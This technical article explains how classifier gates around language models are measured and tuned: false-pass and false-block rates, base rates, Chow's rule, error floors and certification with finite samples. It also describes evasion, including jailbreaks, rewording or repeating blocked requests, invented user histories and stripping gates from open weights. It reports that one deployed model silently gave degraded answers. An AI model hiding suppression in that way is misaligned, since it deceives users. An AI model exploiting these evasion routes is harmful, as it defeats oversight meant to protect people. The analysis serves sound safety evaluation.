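# Classifier Gates on Language-Model Knowledge: Coverage, False Passes and Evasion

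## What a gate does and how its errors are counted

A classifier gate is a separate program that scores each request to a large language model and determines whether the full model may answer. Large models learn some things from their training text that their operators do not want to make available to everyone, such as ways of making a pathogen more dangerous or long passages of copyrighted books. An operator can try to remove that knowledge from the model, or leave it in and use a gate to restrict access.

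Suppose a user asks how a certain plant toxin damages cells. The classifier reads the request and returns a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the request is more likely to fall under the operator's ban. The operator has set the threshold at 0.60, so the gate flags the request and the user never receives the full model's answer. At a score of 0.41, the request would have gone through and the model would have replied as if there were no gate. Some gates keep scoring while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the reply in batches, together with the prompt, and can stop it midway.

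What happens to a flagged request is called suppression, and it takes three forms. The gate can refuse the request, as the system of Cunningham and colleagues does. It can corrupt the input so that the model responds as though it had never learned the subject, as in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Or it can send the request to a weaker model, a method called fallback, which Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5. Users can usually tell that a request has been suppressed, but Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched, some requests about AI development drew deliberately weakened answers with no notice to the user. People cannot complain about false alarms they don't notice, so an operator that hides suppression loses one source of evidence about its errors.

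### Gating compared with changing the weights

A gate does not change a language model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and which carry whatever the model has learned. Machine unlearning, in its original sense, does change the weights, to try to produce a model that behaves as if certain training data had never existed. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing information from a model's weights and suppressing it in the model's outputs. They class filters as changes to the system around the model, and note that suppressed information may still be in the weights.

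Removal also has gaps. Bogen and colleagues note that an image model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something very close to him, because it generalises from the remaining data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) collect evidence in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, that many methods meant to erase knowledge from a model's weights may in practice only hide it. Developers can also keep the material out of the training data from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

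A gate protects only where every request has to pass through it, and anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious actors can delete the code that blocks harmful uses of open-weight models, which anyone may download. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that guard models, the classifiers or small language models that label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, are useful at deployment but cannot stop someone from retraining the weights. Liu and colleagues assume in their threat model that users have a chat window or a programming interface, and no access to the weights. Every error rate below rests on the same assumption. The operator can update a gate quickly, by moving a threshold or retraining a small classifier, without touching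 the large model.

### Gates as selective prediction

Machine learning already has a theory of systems that may decline to answer. It goes back to the 1950s and to Chow's rule, which gives the best point at which to abstain when errors and abstentions have known costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, define a selective model as a pair (f, g). The function f makes predictions. The function g looks at an input x and returns 1 or 0: at 1 the system outputs f(x), at 0 it outputs "don't know". Two quantities describe such a system. Coverage is the average of g, the share of inputs that get an answer. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

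selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

A system can usually lower its error rate by declining to answer when it is least confident. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network mislabelled 6.79% of images when it had to label all of them. When it could skip the 30% it scored as least reliable, it mislabelled 0.32% of the rest. Plotting the error rate on answered inputs (risk) against the share answered (coverage) shows this trade-off at every level of coverage.

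A language model behind a gate fits this scheme if f is the full model and g is the gate. Accepting means that the full model answers, and abstaining means suppression. The loss is 1 for a prohibited request, meaning one that the operator's policy says the full model should not answer, and 0 for a permitted request. Selective risk is then the share of prohibited requests among those the full model answers. If the gate accepts every request, selective risk equals the share of prohibited requests in the traffic, which is the baseline for judging any gate.

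Unlike a classical selective predictor, which abstains to avoid wrong answers, a gate is meant to block correct answers to prohibited requests. The model's confidence in its answer, the usual basis for abstention, is therefore little help, since the model may be most confident about the instructions its operator wants to withhold. The score has to measure whether the request is prohibited. The loss also counts a prohibited request that passes the same way whether the reply is useless or an expert's recipe, so selective risk measures exposure rather than harm.

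The labels also differ in that they depend on a policy, which can change, while the label "cat" on a photograph does not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting a classifier's rules to add detailed exemptions for benign uses. It counts a block as a false positive only if the content was outside the classifier's intended scope. Virology that could serve both medicine and weapons is inside that scope, so the count leaves out honest virologists who lose access to it. This kind of error rate measures how closely the gate follows the policy, and what legitimate users lose under the policy itself has to be measured separately.

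### The error rates

Five quantities are enough to describe a gate's performance. Prevalence comes from the traffic, the two error rates come from the gate's behaviour on each class of request, and the remaining two follow from those:

- prevalence, π = prohibited requests / all requests
- false-pass rate, p = prohibited requests that the gate lets through / all prohibited requests
- false-block rate, b = permitted requests that the gate suppresses / all permitted requests
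- coverage = πp + (1 − π)(1 − b)
- selective risk = πp / coverage

Moving the threshold lowers either p or b and raises the other. In the toxin example, a threshold of 0.40 instead of 0.60 would block more prohibited requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to be more confident that harmful ones do not get through.

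The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome is treated as positive. Cunningham and colleagues label harmful exchanges 1, and for Liu and colleagues a positive prediction means that the model should forget, so in both papers a false positive is a false block. In selective prediction, 1 usually marks an input that the system accepts, and if acceptance is treated as the positive outcome, a false positive is a false pass. The direction of the score also varies. Geifman and El-Yaniv's system answers when the score reaches the threshold, while the system in Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis on selective prediction, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, answers when the score is at or below it.

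"Coverage" also has other meanings. In conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidate labels, it is the probability that the set contains the true label. The term "guarantee level" distinguishes that probability from the share of requests answered. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) add "tool coverage", the share of an agent's tool calls that involve a tool that appeared in the detector's training data.

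### One million requests

Suppose 1,000,000 requests reach a gate and 100 of them are prohibited. The gate has a false-block rate of 0.1% and a false-pass rate of 5%, which would be good by most standards. It blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 permitted requests. It also blocks 95 of the prohibited requests and lets 5 through. The table compares this case with the same gate when prohibited requests are ten times as common.

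| | 100 prohibited per million | 1,000 prohibited per million |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests blocked | about 1,000 | 999 |
| Prohibited requests blocked | 95 | 950 |
| Prohibited requests passed | 5 | 50 |
| Coverage | 99.89% | 99.81% |
| Selective risk | 5 per million | 50 per million |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 9% | about 49% |

Without a gate, the selective risk in the left-hand column would be 100 per million. The gate cuts it by a factor of twenty and blocks about one permitted request in a thousand, but only about 9% of its blocks are correct. The right-hand column has the same classifier but more prohibited requests, so nearly half of the blocks are correct and ten times as many prohibited requests get through.

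The odds that a block is correct equal the odds that a request is prohibited, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (1 − p) / b, which is how many times more likely the gate is to block a prohibited request than a permitted one. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. Half the blocks would be correct only if the ratio reached (1 − π) / π, or 9,999. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict rare violence, derives the same bound and gives 99 as the necessary ratio at a prevalence of 1%. Catching every prohibited request (p = 0) would raise the share of correct blocks only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reaching half would require cutting the false-block rate to about a tenth of its current value.

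Detectors behave in tests as the formula predicts. Abbasi and colleagues tested classifiers that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has hijacked it. One of them ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, about twelve false alarms for each true one. The share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. A gate's false-block rate therefore applies only to a particular mix of permitted requests. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, far above any plausible share in ordinary use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor for harmful behaviour, assumes a share of 8%,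 and even at that share two of the models tested were wrong in more than half of their flags.

A precision of 9% may be tolerable if a block only refuses one answer, but it would be indefensible as grounds for closing accounts. About ten of every eleven flags would fall on someone who had asked nothing prohibited.

Operators often report a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the gate suppresses. This equals one minus coverage and is not the same as the false-block rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on real traffic. The flag rate and the false-block rate are nearly equal when prohibited requests are very rare, but in the right-hand column of the table the flag rate is 0.19%, almost double the false-block rate. False passes are harder to observe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues'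 system, reports an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. At 100 prohibited requests per million, such a sample would contain 0.5 prohibited requests on average. It can be used to estimate how often a gate blocks permitted requests, but it provides almost no information about false passes. To measure those, the developers used a separate collection of jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. False-pass rates therefore usually come from constructed examples, while false-block rates come from ordinary traffic.

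### Changing data and the two meanings of calibration

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a gate and the data it receives in use. The tenfold rise in prevalence is a mild case, because p and b stay fixed and anyone can recompute the other quantities. A change in the requests themselves, such as a new language or a new branch of science, can alter p and b without warning. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another, and none ranked attacks better than chance. One of those designs was nearly perfect when trained and tested within the second collection. An adversary who picks inputs in order to pass also causes a shift, by looking for the gate's weak spots.

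Statistical guarantees for a threshold usually depend on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling past and future examples together would not change their joint distribution. Suppose an operator has scores for 99 prohibited requests and a hundredth arrives. If all 100 are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest known score therefore limits the chance of a false pass to 5%, even with a poor classifier, though a poor classifier will block more permitted requests. Setting thresholds this way is called conformal calibration. Exchangeability fails once a user rewords a blocked request and tries again, because the later request then depends on what the gate did to the earlier one.

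In the older sense of calibration, a classifier has good probability calibration if, for example, about 30% of the requests to which it gives a 30% chance of being prohibited are prohibited. Good probability calibration is little evidence that a gate works. A classifier that assigned every request a probability of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated on the traffic in the example but could not tell any two requests apart. Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a classifier learned its probabilities from a training set in which half the requests were prohibited, a request it scored at 90% would have only about a 0.09% chance of being prohibited in traffic with 100 prohibited requests per million.

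Threshold calibration means choosing the cut-off from held-out data so that some error rate meets a target. Cunningham and colleagues set one gate's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only the order of the scores matters when choosing a threshold, so a gate can have a well-chosen threshold even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Rabanser shows that, for the same reason, rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot repair a classifier that ranks requests wrongly. The data must be held out because a threshold chosen on training data can miss its target on new inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a threshold on an ordinary network's training images so that the network would answer 75% of inputs, but it answered only 64% of the test images.

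## Theory: the best error rates any gate can reach

Moving a gate's threshold reduces either false passes or false blocks but increases the other. An operator who can assign a numerical loss to each kind of error can use Chow's rule to choose the threshold. The more permitted and prohibited requests resemble each other, the less both error rates can be reduced together, and training can't remove this limit.

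### Chow's rule for a gate

Let q be the probability that a request is prohibited, given everything the gate can see. Suppose that a false pass costs A, a false block costs B and a correct decision costs nothing. Answering the request then costs qA on average, and suppressing it costs (1 − q)B. Suppression is cheaper when

qA > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q > B / (A + B)

If a false pass is 10,000 times as harmful as a false block, the best gate suppresses any request whose probability of being prohibited is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. It therefore suppresses a request with a 0.02% chance of being prohibited, even though that request is almost certainly harmless. In traffic with 100 prohibited requests per million, the average probability is 0.01%, which is almost exactly the threshold. If B is the loss from one false block, an operator with no classifier would lose 1,000,000B per million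 requests by answering everything and 999,900B by suppressing everything. A classifier reduces this loss by identifying the many requests whose probability is far below the average, so that the full model can answer them.

The gate in the earlier example, with a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 0.1%, has an error cost of about 51,000B per million requests. Its five false passes account for 50,000B of that. With these costs, the operator should accept up to 10,000 more false blocks to stop one more false pass.

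A milder form of suppression, such as answering with a weaker model, lowers B. Suppose that the weaker answer harms a legitimate user only a tenth as much as a refusal would. The threshold then falls from about 0.01% to about 0.001%, so the operator should suppress more requests. But the weaker model's answer to a prohibited request may still do some harm, A′. Suppression then prevents only A − A′ of harm, and the threshold becomes B / (A − A′ + B). With B at a tenth of its former value, the operator should still suppress more requests than it would if it refused them, provided that the weaker model prevents more than about a tenth of the harm.

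Chow's own rule assigns the same loss to every abstention, whether or not the abstention prevented a mistake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state that the rule is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. A gate following this rule would suppress when q exceeds B/A. With the values of A and B above, that threshold is 1/10,000 instead of 1/10,001, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters when a false pass is so much worse than a needless suppression.

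The rule needs accurate values of q, which are hard to check when q is very small. In a sample of 10,000 labelled requests, an operator would expect to find one prohibited request if the true probability is 0.01% and two if it is 0.02%, so the sample is too small to distinguish these probabilities reliably. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A gate could use one threshold for virology and another for network security.

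Accurate probabilities would also let the operator estimate false passes without labelling anything. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate varies with the threshold. The same reasoning applies to a gate, because the expected number of prohibited requests it passes is the sum of q over all the requests it passes. If lowering the threshold from 0.02% to 0.01% flags 5,000 more requests per million, the gate catches an expected 0.5 to 1 more prohibited requests per million.

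### Targets instead of prices

Few operators could say how many refused homework questions are as bad as one answered question about a pathogen, so they may find it easier to set a target. An operator can cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same form of optimal rule as Chow's. The gate answers when q is below a cut-off, suppresses when q is above it, and answers with a fixed probability when q equals it. Only the values of the cut-off and that probability differ between the three problems.

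Selective risk is an average over every request the full model answers, so a gate can meet a target of 5 prohibited requests per million answered while letting through some requests with a q above 5 per million, as long as enough very safe requests offset them. For example, if 900,000 requests have a q of 1 per million and another 100,000 have a q of 20 per million, answering all of them gives a selective risk of 2.9 per million.

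Answering at random matters when many requests share a score. Consider a classifier that returns only three labels:

| Label | Requests per million | Prohibited requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 990,000 | 5 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 15 |
| High | 1,000 | 80 |

Suppose the operator wants coverage of at least 99.5%. Answering only the "low" requests gives 99.0%. Answering all the "medium" ones as well gives 99.9%, with a selective risk of 20 per million. If the gate instead answers each "medium" request with probability 5/9, coverage is exactly 99.5% and the selective risk falls to 13.4 per million. The gate would have to make this random choice once for each text, not once for each submission, because a new choice every time would let about 91% of "medium" requests through within three attempts. Franc and colleagues note that a continuous score usually makes randomisation unnecessary,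 since almost no requests fall exactly on the cut-off.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, leads to the same ranking of requests without using the relative weights of the two errors or how common prohibited requests are. The ranking is by likelihood ratio, which for a gate is how many times more common a text is among prohibited requests than among permitted ones. Among all gates with the same false-block rate, a gate that blocks the texts with the highest likelihood ratios has the lowest false-pass rate. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply the lemma to selective classification, with correct and incorrect predictions in place of permitted and prohibited requests. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) uses it for text classification, capping one error rate and minimising the other.

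Bayes' rule connects the lemma to Chow's rule. The odds that a request is prohibited, q / (1 − q), equal its likelihood ratio multiplied by π / (1 − π). A cut-off on q is therefore also a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, and Chow's rule amounts to suppressing a request when

likelihood ratio > B(1 − π) / (Aπ)

With A = 10,000B and 100 prohibited requests per million, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1, so the gate should suppress any text that is more common among prohibited requests than among permitted ones. With 1,000 prohibited requests per million, the right-hand side drops to 0.1, and the gate should suppress even text that is nine times as common among permitted requests as among prohibited ones.

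Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a sentence, so a real gate has to approximate it. Heng and Soh build scores that compare an input's distance from examples a classifier got right with its distance from examples it got wrong. They prove that one of these scores approaches the optimum as the number of examples grows. A gate could use the same construction with requests known to be permitted and requests known to be prohibited.

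### The floor on the two error rates

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two distributions are, here those of prohibited and permitted requests. Any set of possible requests contains some share of the prohibited requests and some share of the permitted ones. TV is the largest difference between those two shares over all such sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

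The requests that a gate blocks form one such set. It contains a share 1 − p of the prohibited requests and a share b of the permitted ones, so

(1 − p) − b ≤ TV, and therefore p + b ≥ 1 − TV

Randomising a gate's decisions does not lower the minimum error, because a randomised gate's error rates are averages of the error rates of fixed gates. A gate reaches this minimum by suppressing every text with a likelihood ratio above 1. The connection between this distance and the minimum error is a classical result. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) extends it to other measures of difference, and *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) gives a version for classes that are not equally common.

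The floor limits only the sum of the two rates. To find the lowest false-pass rate at a particular false-block rate, the operator needs the curve of best achievable pairs. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) calls this curve the trade-off function and treats it as the complete description of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data, involves the same problem of distinguishing two distributions.

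The curve has a simple formula when the scores of permitted and prohibited requests both follow normal distributions with equal spread. Measure the scores in standard deviations and let μ be the distance between the two averages. The lowest possible false-pass rate, which *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) derives from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − μ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A false-block rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average permitted request. If prohibited requests average 3, slightly more than half of them score below the threshold and pass.

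| Separation μ | Lowest possible p + b | False passes at b = 1% | False passes at b = 0.1% | False passes at b = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.4% | 25% | 54% | 76% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 18% | 39% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10% |

At a false-block rate of 0.1%, a classifier with a separation of 3 would miss more than half of prohibited requests. The same classifier would rank a random prohibited request above a random permitted one 98.3% of the time, which most evaluations would count as excellent. Ranking accuracy averages over all thresholds, but a gate for rare requests uses a threshold at the extreme where very few permitted requests are blocked.

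The earlier gate, with 5% false passes and 0.1% false blocks, would have a separation of about 4.7 if its scores were normal. At A = 10,000B and 100 prohibited requests per million, its best threshold is midway between the average scores for permitted and prohibited requests, where both error rates are about 0.9%. The total loss per million requests falls from 51,000B to about 18,000B, but the gate blocks nine times as many permitted requests. An operator that keeps the false-block rate at 0.1% is treating a false pass as only about 330 times as bad as a false block. The calculation cannot determine the right ratio, but an operator can use it to check whether its threshold matches what it has said about the dangers.

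If the two distributions overlap everywhere, pushing false passes towards zero means refusing more and more permitted requests. With a separation of 3, a gate that passes 0.1% of prohibited requests can answer only 46% of permitted ones, and a gate that passes one in a million can answer about 4%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) bases an impossibility theorem on this effect, for a gate that approves or rejects changes an AI system makes to itself. If the allowed rate of false acceptances falls fast enough to keep their expected total finite over an endless series of changes, the expected number of good changes accepted is also finite.

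The theorem does not apply to a request gate, for two reasons. First, the gate's operator usually tolerates a steady rate of false passes and does not need their total to stay finite. Second, the theorem assumes that unsafe changes can turn up anywhere that safe ones do, which is not true of ordinary chatbot traffic. A question about pathogens cannot have the same text as a plain request for a pancake recipe, so a gate can pass many requests at practically no risk. The normal model, in which the distributions overlap everywhere, is too pessimistic about those requests. It may be too optimistic about permitted requests near the boundary if there are more of them than a normal distribution implies.

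### Weak classifiers and ambiguous requests

A gate can fall short because its classifier is poor or because its input does not show whether the request is permitted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates these two causes. It starts from an ideal system that ranks every input it would get right ahead of every input it would get wrong. An ideal gate would therefore rank every permitted request ahead of every prohibited one. If 100 requests per million were prohibited, it could answer the other 99.99% at zero selective risk.

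A real system's shortfall from the ideal is provably at most the sum of five terms. The first is Bayes noise, the error that remains even when the exact probability of each label given the input is known. The next three account for a model too limited to learn the best rule, scores that put inputs in the wrong order, and chance variation in a finite test set. The fifth covers imperfect training and distribution shift. In experiments on synthetic data and on image and language benchmarks, Bayes noise and limited model capacity could each cause a substantial shortfall.

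More data or a larger model can reduce the errors caused by a weak classifier. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound on this improvement. A learned detector can converge on the idealised detector it approximates and still misclassify requests, because the idealised detector itself has a single threshold and a fixed limit on false alarms.

Dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, are the main source of Bayes noise for a gate. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus evade immunity could type the same sentence. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limitation in computer security, where a gate cannot tell from a request's text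 whether a defender or an attacker sent it. It adds that this limitation does not imply a particular error rate, because the rate depends on how often each group sends such requests.

Suppose that a million requests include 100 prohibited ones, and that 40 of those use texts that legitimate researchers also send, 2,000 times in total. A classifier that reads only the text cannot tell these 40 prohibited requests from the 2,000 legitimate ones. Blocking all 2,040 gives a false-block rate of 0.2%, and passing them all gives a false-pass rate of at least 40%. If the operator caps the false-block rate at 0.1%, the gate can block at most half of them, so at least 20% of all prohibited requests get through, even if the gate classifies the other 997,960 requests perfectly.

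The sum p + b does not reflect this problem. Its floor in this example is only 0.2%, because blocking the whole group affects so small a share of traffic. Under Chow's rule with A = 10,000B, the gate should also block the group, since about 2% of the group's requests are prohibited and the threshold is 0.01%. This would block 2,000 researchers, 50 for every malicious sender.

An operator can define the overlap away by prohibiting the text for everyone. Blocking a researcher's request then no longer counts as a false block, though the researcher loses just as much. Anthropic counts false positives this way for its biology classifiers.

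It is not yet known how common such requests are. For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) drew real questions from a public computer-security forum, and three experts reviewed 300 candidates. The final set contains 50 benign requests, 50 high-risk ones and 50 that the experts judged ambiguous because the capability was dual-use or the asker's authorisation was unclear. The researchers chose the even split, so it can't be used to estimate the share of ambiguous requests in real traffic. Experts can also judge a request high-risk despite an innocent explanation. One asker wanted to test a website against password guessing that appeared to come from many addresses, and the experts classed the question as high-risk because it sought a way around a limit on login attempts.

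Rabanser and Papernot recommend collecting additional or repeated labels to reduce Bayes noise. This helps when annotators disagree about what a text means, but not when the meaning is clear and the sender is unknown.

### What information about the user changes

Adding information to the gate's input can lower the floor and can never raise it, because the best gate could always ignore the addition. In the dual-use example, suppose that the operator can check a professional credential, and that 90% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones come from people who hold it. The group of 2,040 splits into two:

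| | Legitimate | Malicious | Chance of being prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender holds the credential | 1,800 | 2 | 0.11% |
| Sender does not | 200 | 38 | 16% |

If the gate suppresses only requests from people without the credential, it makes 200 false blocks instead of 2,000 and passes 2 malicious requests instead of 40, which no classifier that reads only the text can match.

Whether the gate should then answer credential holders depends on how much more harm a false pass does than a false block. At A = 10,000B, the two false passes do 20,000B of harm, while blocking all 1,800 legitimate requests would do only 1,800B, so Chow's rule would still block these requests. Answering is better only if fewer than about 0.45% of the malicious requests come from credential holders, or if a false pass does less than about 900 times as much harm as a false block. Wybitul argues that offering verification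 to people an operator would otherwise refuse doesn't hurt safety, as long as the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. On these numbers, a check that turned away 95% of adversaries would be too weak for the most dangerous subjects but good enough for many others.

The information also has to be hard to fake. Wybitul points out that current systems infer a user's purpose from the prompt and the chat history, which the user supplies. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* accepts that a claim of authorisation can help sort requests, but does not treat it as independent proof. If both kinds of sender are equally likely to provide a reassuring history, the history has the same distribution in both groups and does not lower the minimum error rate.

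Invented histories still affect how models respond. Yang and colleagues gave eight models the 50 ambiguous requests after different invented conversations. The models helped in 57.8% of cases after a history of refusals, 75.3% with no history, and 81.0% after a history of acceptances. The models themselves made most of these decisions, rather than separate gates, but the experiment shows that context can change how often a system helps by more than 20 percentage points, even when that context contains no true information about the user. The operator's own records, such as an account's past requests, are harder to invent and may be more informative.

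Discarding information can worsen the best error rates a gate can reach. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) considers an observer who tries to tell two normal distributions apart but sees only which unit interval a value falls in. The observer can still reach the best error rates with thresholds at the interval boundaries, but has to randomise between them and does worse there. For a gate with a separation of 3, rounding scores down to whole standard deviations raises the lowest false-pass rate from 54% to 59% at a false-block rate of 0.1%.

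### Learning from a finite sample

So far we have assumed that the gate's designer knows both distributions. In practice, a designer has a limited number of labelled examples, which limits the performance they can guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe this limit with a risk-coverage curve. For a given number of examples and a given set of candidate rules, the curve separates the combinations of risk and coverage that some learning algorithm can guarantee from those that none can.

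El-Yaniv and Wiener focus mainly on the end of the curve where the risk is exactly zero. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and makes a prediction only when those rules agree. A gate built this way would pass a request only if every remaining rule labelled it permitted. It would have no false passes, because the true rule is among those that remain. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of inputs on which the remaining rules disagree shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. No such guarantee holds for infinite sets of rules in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, in which any learner that ensures zero risk must reject every input.

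The strategy assumes noise-free data, meaning that one of the candidate rules labels every input correctly. Dual-use requests break that assumption because the same text can need different labels, and a rule can give it only one. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extend the approach to noisy data with a weaker goal. Their method matches the best candidate rule on the inputs it accepts, but that rule may itself make mistakes. The exact method takes too much computation to use in practice, so they test an approximation.

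Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a more practical procedure that starts from a trained classifier and a target error rate. They rank m labelled examples by the classifier's confidence and use binary search to find a confidence threshold, which takes about log₂ m steps. At each step they count the mistakes among the accepted examples and use the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, they try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. They divide the allowed chance of failure, δ, by the number of steps so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

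They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, using about 5,000 small photographs and δ = 0.1%. The resulting system answered 78.6% of new images and mislabelled 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they could guarantee that the right label was among the system's top five guesses for 98% of answered images, at almost 60% coverage.

A gate needs far lower rates than that. To certify a selective risk of 5 per million with the same δ, an operator would need about two million labelled requests that the gate had passed, none of them prohibited. If the gate's true selective risk were 5 per million, a sample of that size would contain about ten prohibited requests on average, so the operator would almost certainly fail to certify it. Even certifying a bound of 100 per million, which is the risk with no gate at all in the running example, would take nearly 100,000 passed requests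 with none prohibited.

Bounding the false-pass rate directly takes much less data. If a gate with a threshold fixed in advance blocks all of 135 randomly drawn prohibited requests, the operator can be 99.9% confident that its false-pass rate is below 5%. Conformal calibration also needs less data when an operator applies it to prohibited requests alone. The difficulty is drawing the requests at random, since developers cannot sample from the people the gate is meant to stop.

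Coverage is the easiest quantity to control because it requires no labels. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv set the threshold on separate unlabelled data and use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to limit how far coverage can deviate from its target. With a million requests and a 0.1% probability that the bound fails (δ), the permitted deviation is 0.2 percentage points, which is too loose for a gate that suppresses 0.1% of traffic. An exact binomial bound would be far tighter for such a rare event.

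### What depends on a fixed distribution

A change in traffic does not affect Chow's threshold, which depends only on the costs, but it does change the probabilities that the gate should compare with the threshold. If prohibited requests become ten times as common and nothing else changes, every request's odds of being prohibited rise tenfold, and a gate that keeps using its old probabilities will block too little. The operator can correct this by multiplying the old odds by ten, because each text's likelihood ratio stays the same.

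A change in how people ask is harder to correct for because it alters the likelihood ratios, so a rule that was optimal last month may be far from optimal now. The inequality p + b ≥ 1 − TV holds for any pair of distributions, but the total variation distance (TV) has to be measured again for the new pair. Heng and Soh tested their scores on images and text that differed from the training data and found that the scores outperformed earlier methods. This is evidence, though not a guarantee, that the scores are robust to ordinary variation.

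Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for a threshold requires the labelled examples and future requests to be drawn independently from the same distribution, and an adversary breaks this condition.

A change in the distribution of requests can affect the coverage of El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-risk strategy, but not its accuracy. If all the surviving rules agree on a request, the label is correct, whoever sent the request and however unusual it is. If the rules disagree on more requests, the gate suppresses more. This guarantee requires a true rule that depends on the text alone, so it does not extend to dual-use requests.

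## Theory: changed inputs and deliberate evasion

Suppose a gate lets through 5% of the prohibited requests in its calibration data. An adversary who finds one request in that 5% can send it a thousand times with small variations, and the false-pass rate on this traffic is close to 100%, even though the classifier and its threshold have not changed. The earlier bound fails because it is an average over a distribution that no longer describes the requests. Inputs can also change without an adversary and cause similar errors. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19.

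*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) examines what a learner can guarantee when the test inputs may come from anywhere. It shows that the classifier has to be able to abstain, and that the learner needs the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses where to abstain. In a gate, the classifier would sometimes decline to label a request, and a cautious operator would suppress those requests along with the ones labelled prohibited.

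### Learning an interval on a line

In a simple example, every request is a single number and the prohibited requests are those in some unknown interval. The training examples include permitted requests at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and prohibited ones at 4 and 5. The interval must contain everything from 4 to 5, but its lower end could be anywhere between 2 and 4 and its upper end anywhere between 5 and 8. A classifier that abstains in those two ranges makes no errors, whatever inputs arrive.

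The problem is harder if all the training examples are permitted. The prohibited interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones. Almost every new request falls in one of these gaps, so a classifier that abstained in all of them would be useless. A classifier that labelled every gap as permitted would pass every request an adversary sent from the prohibited interval.

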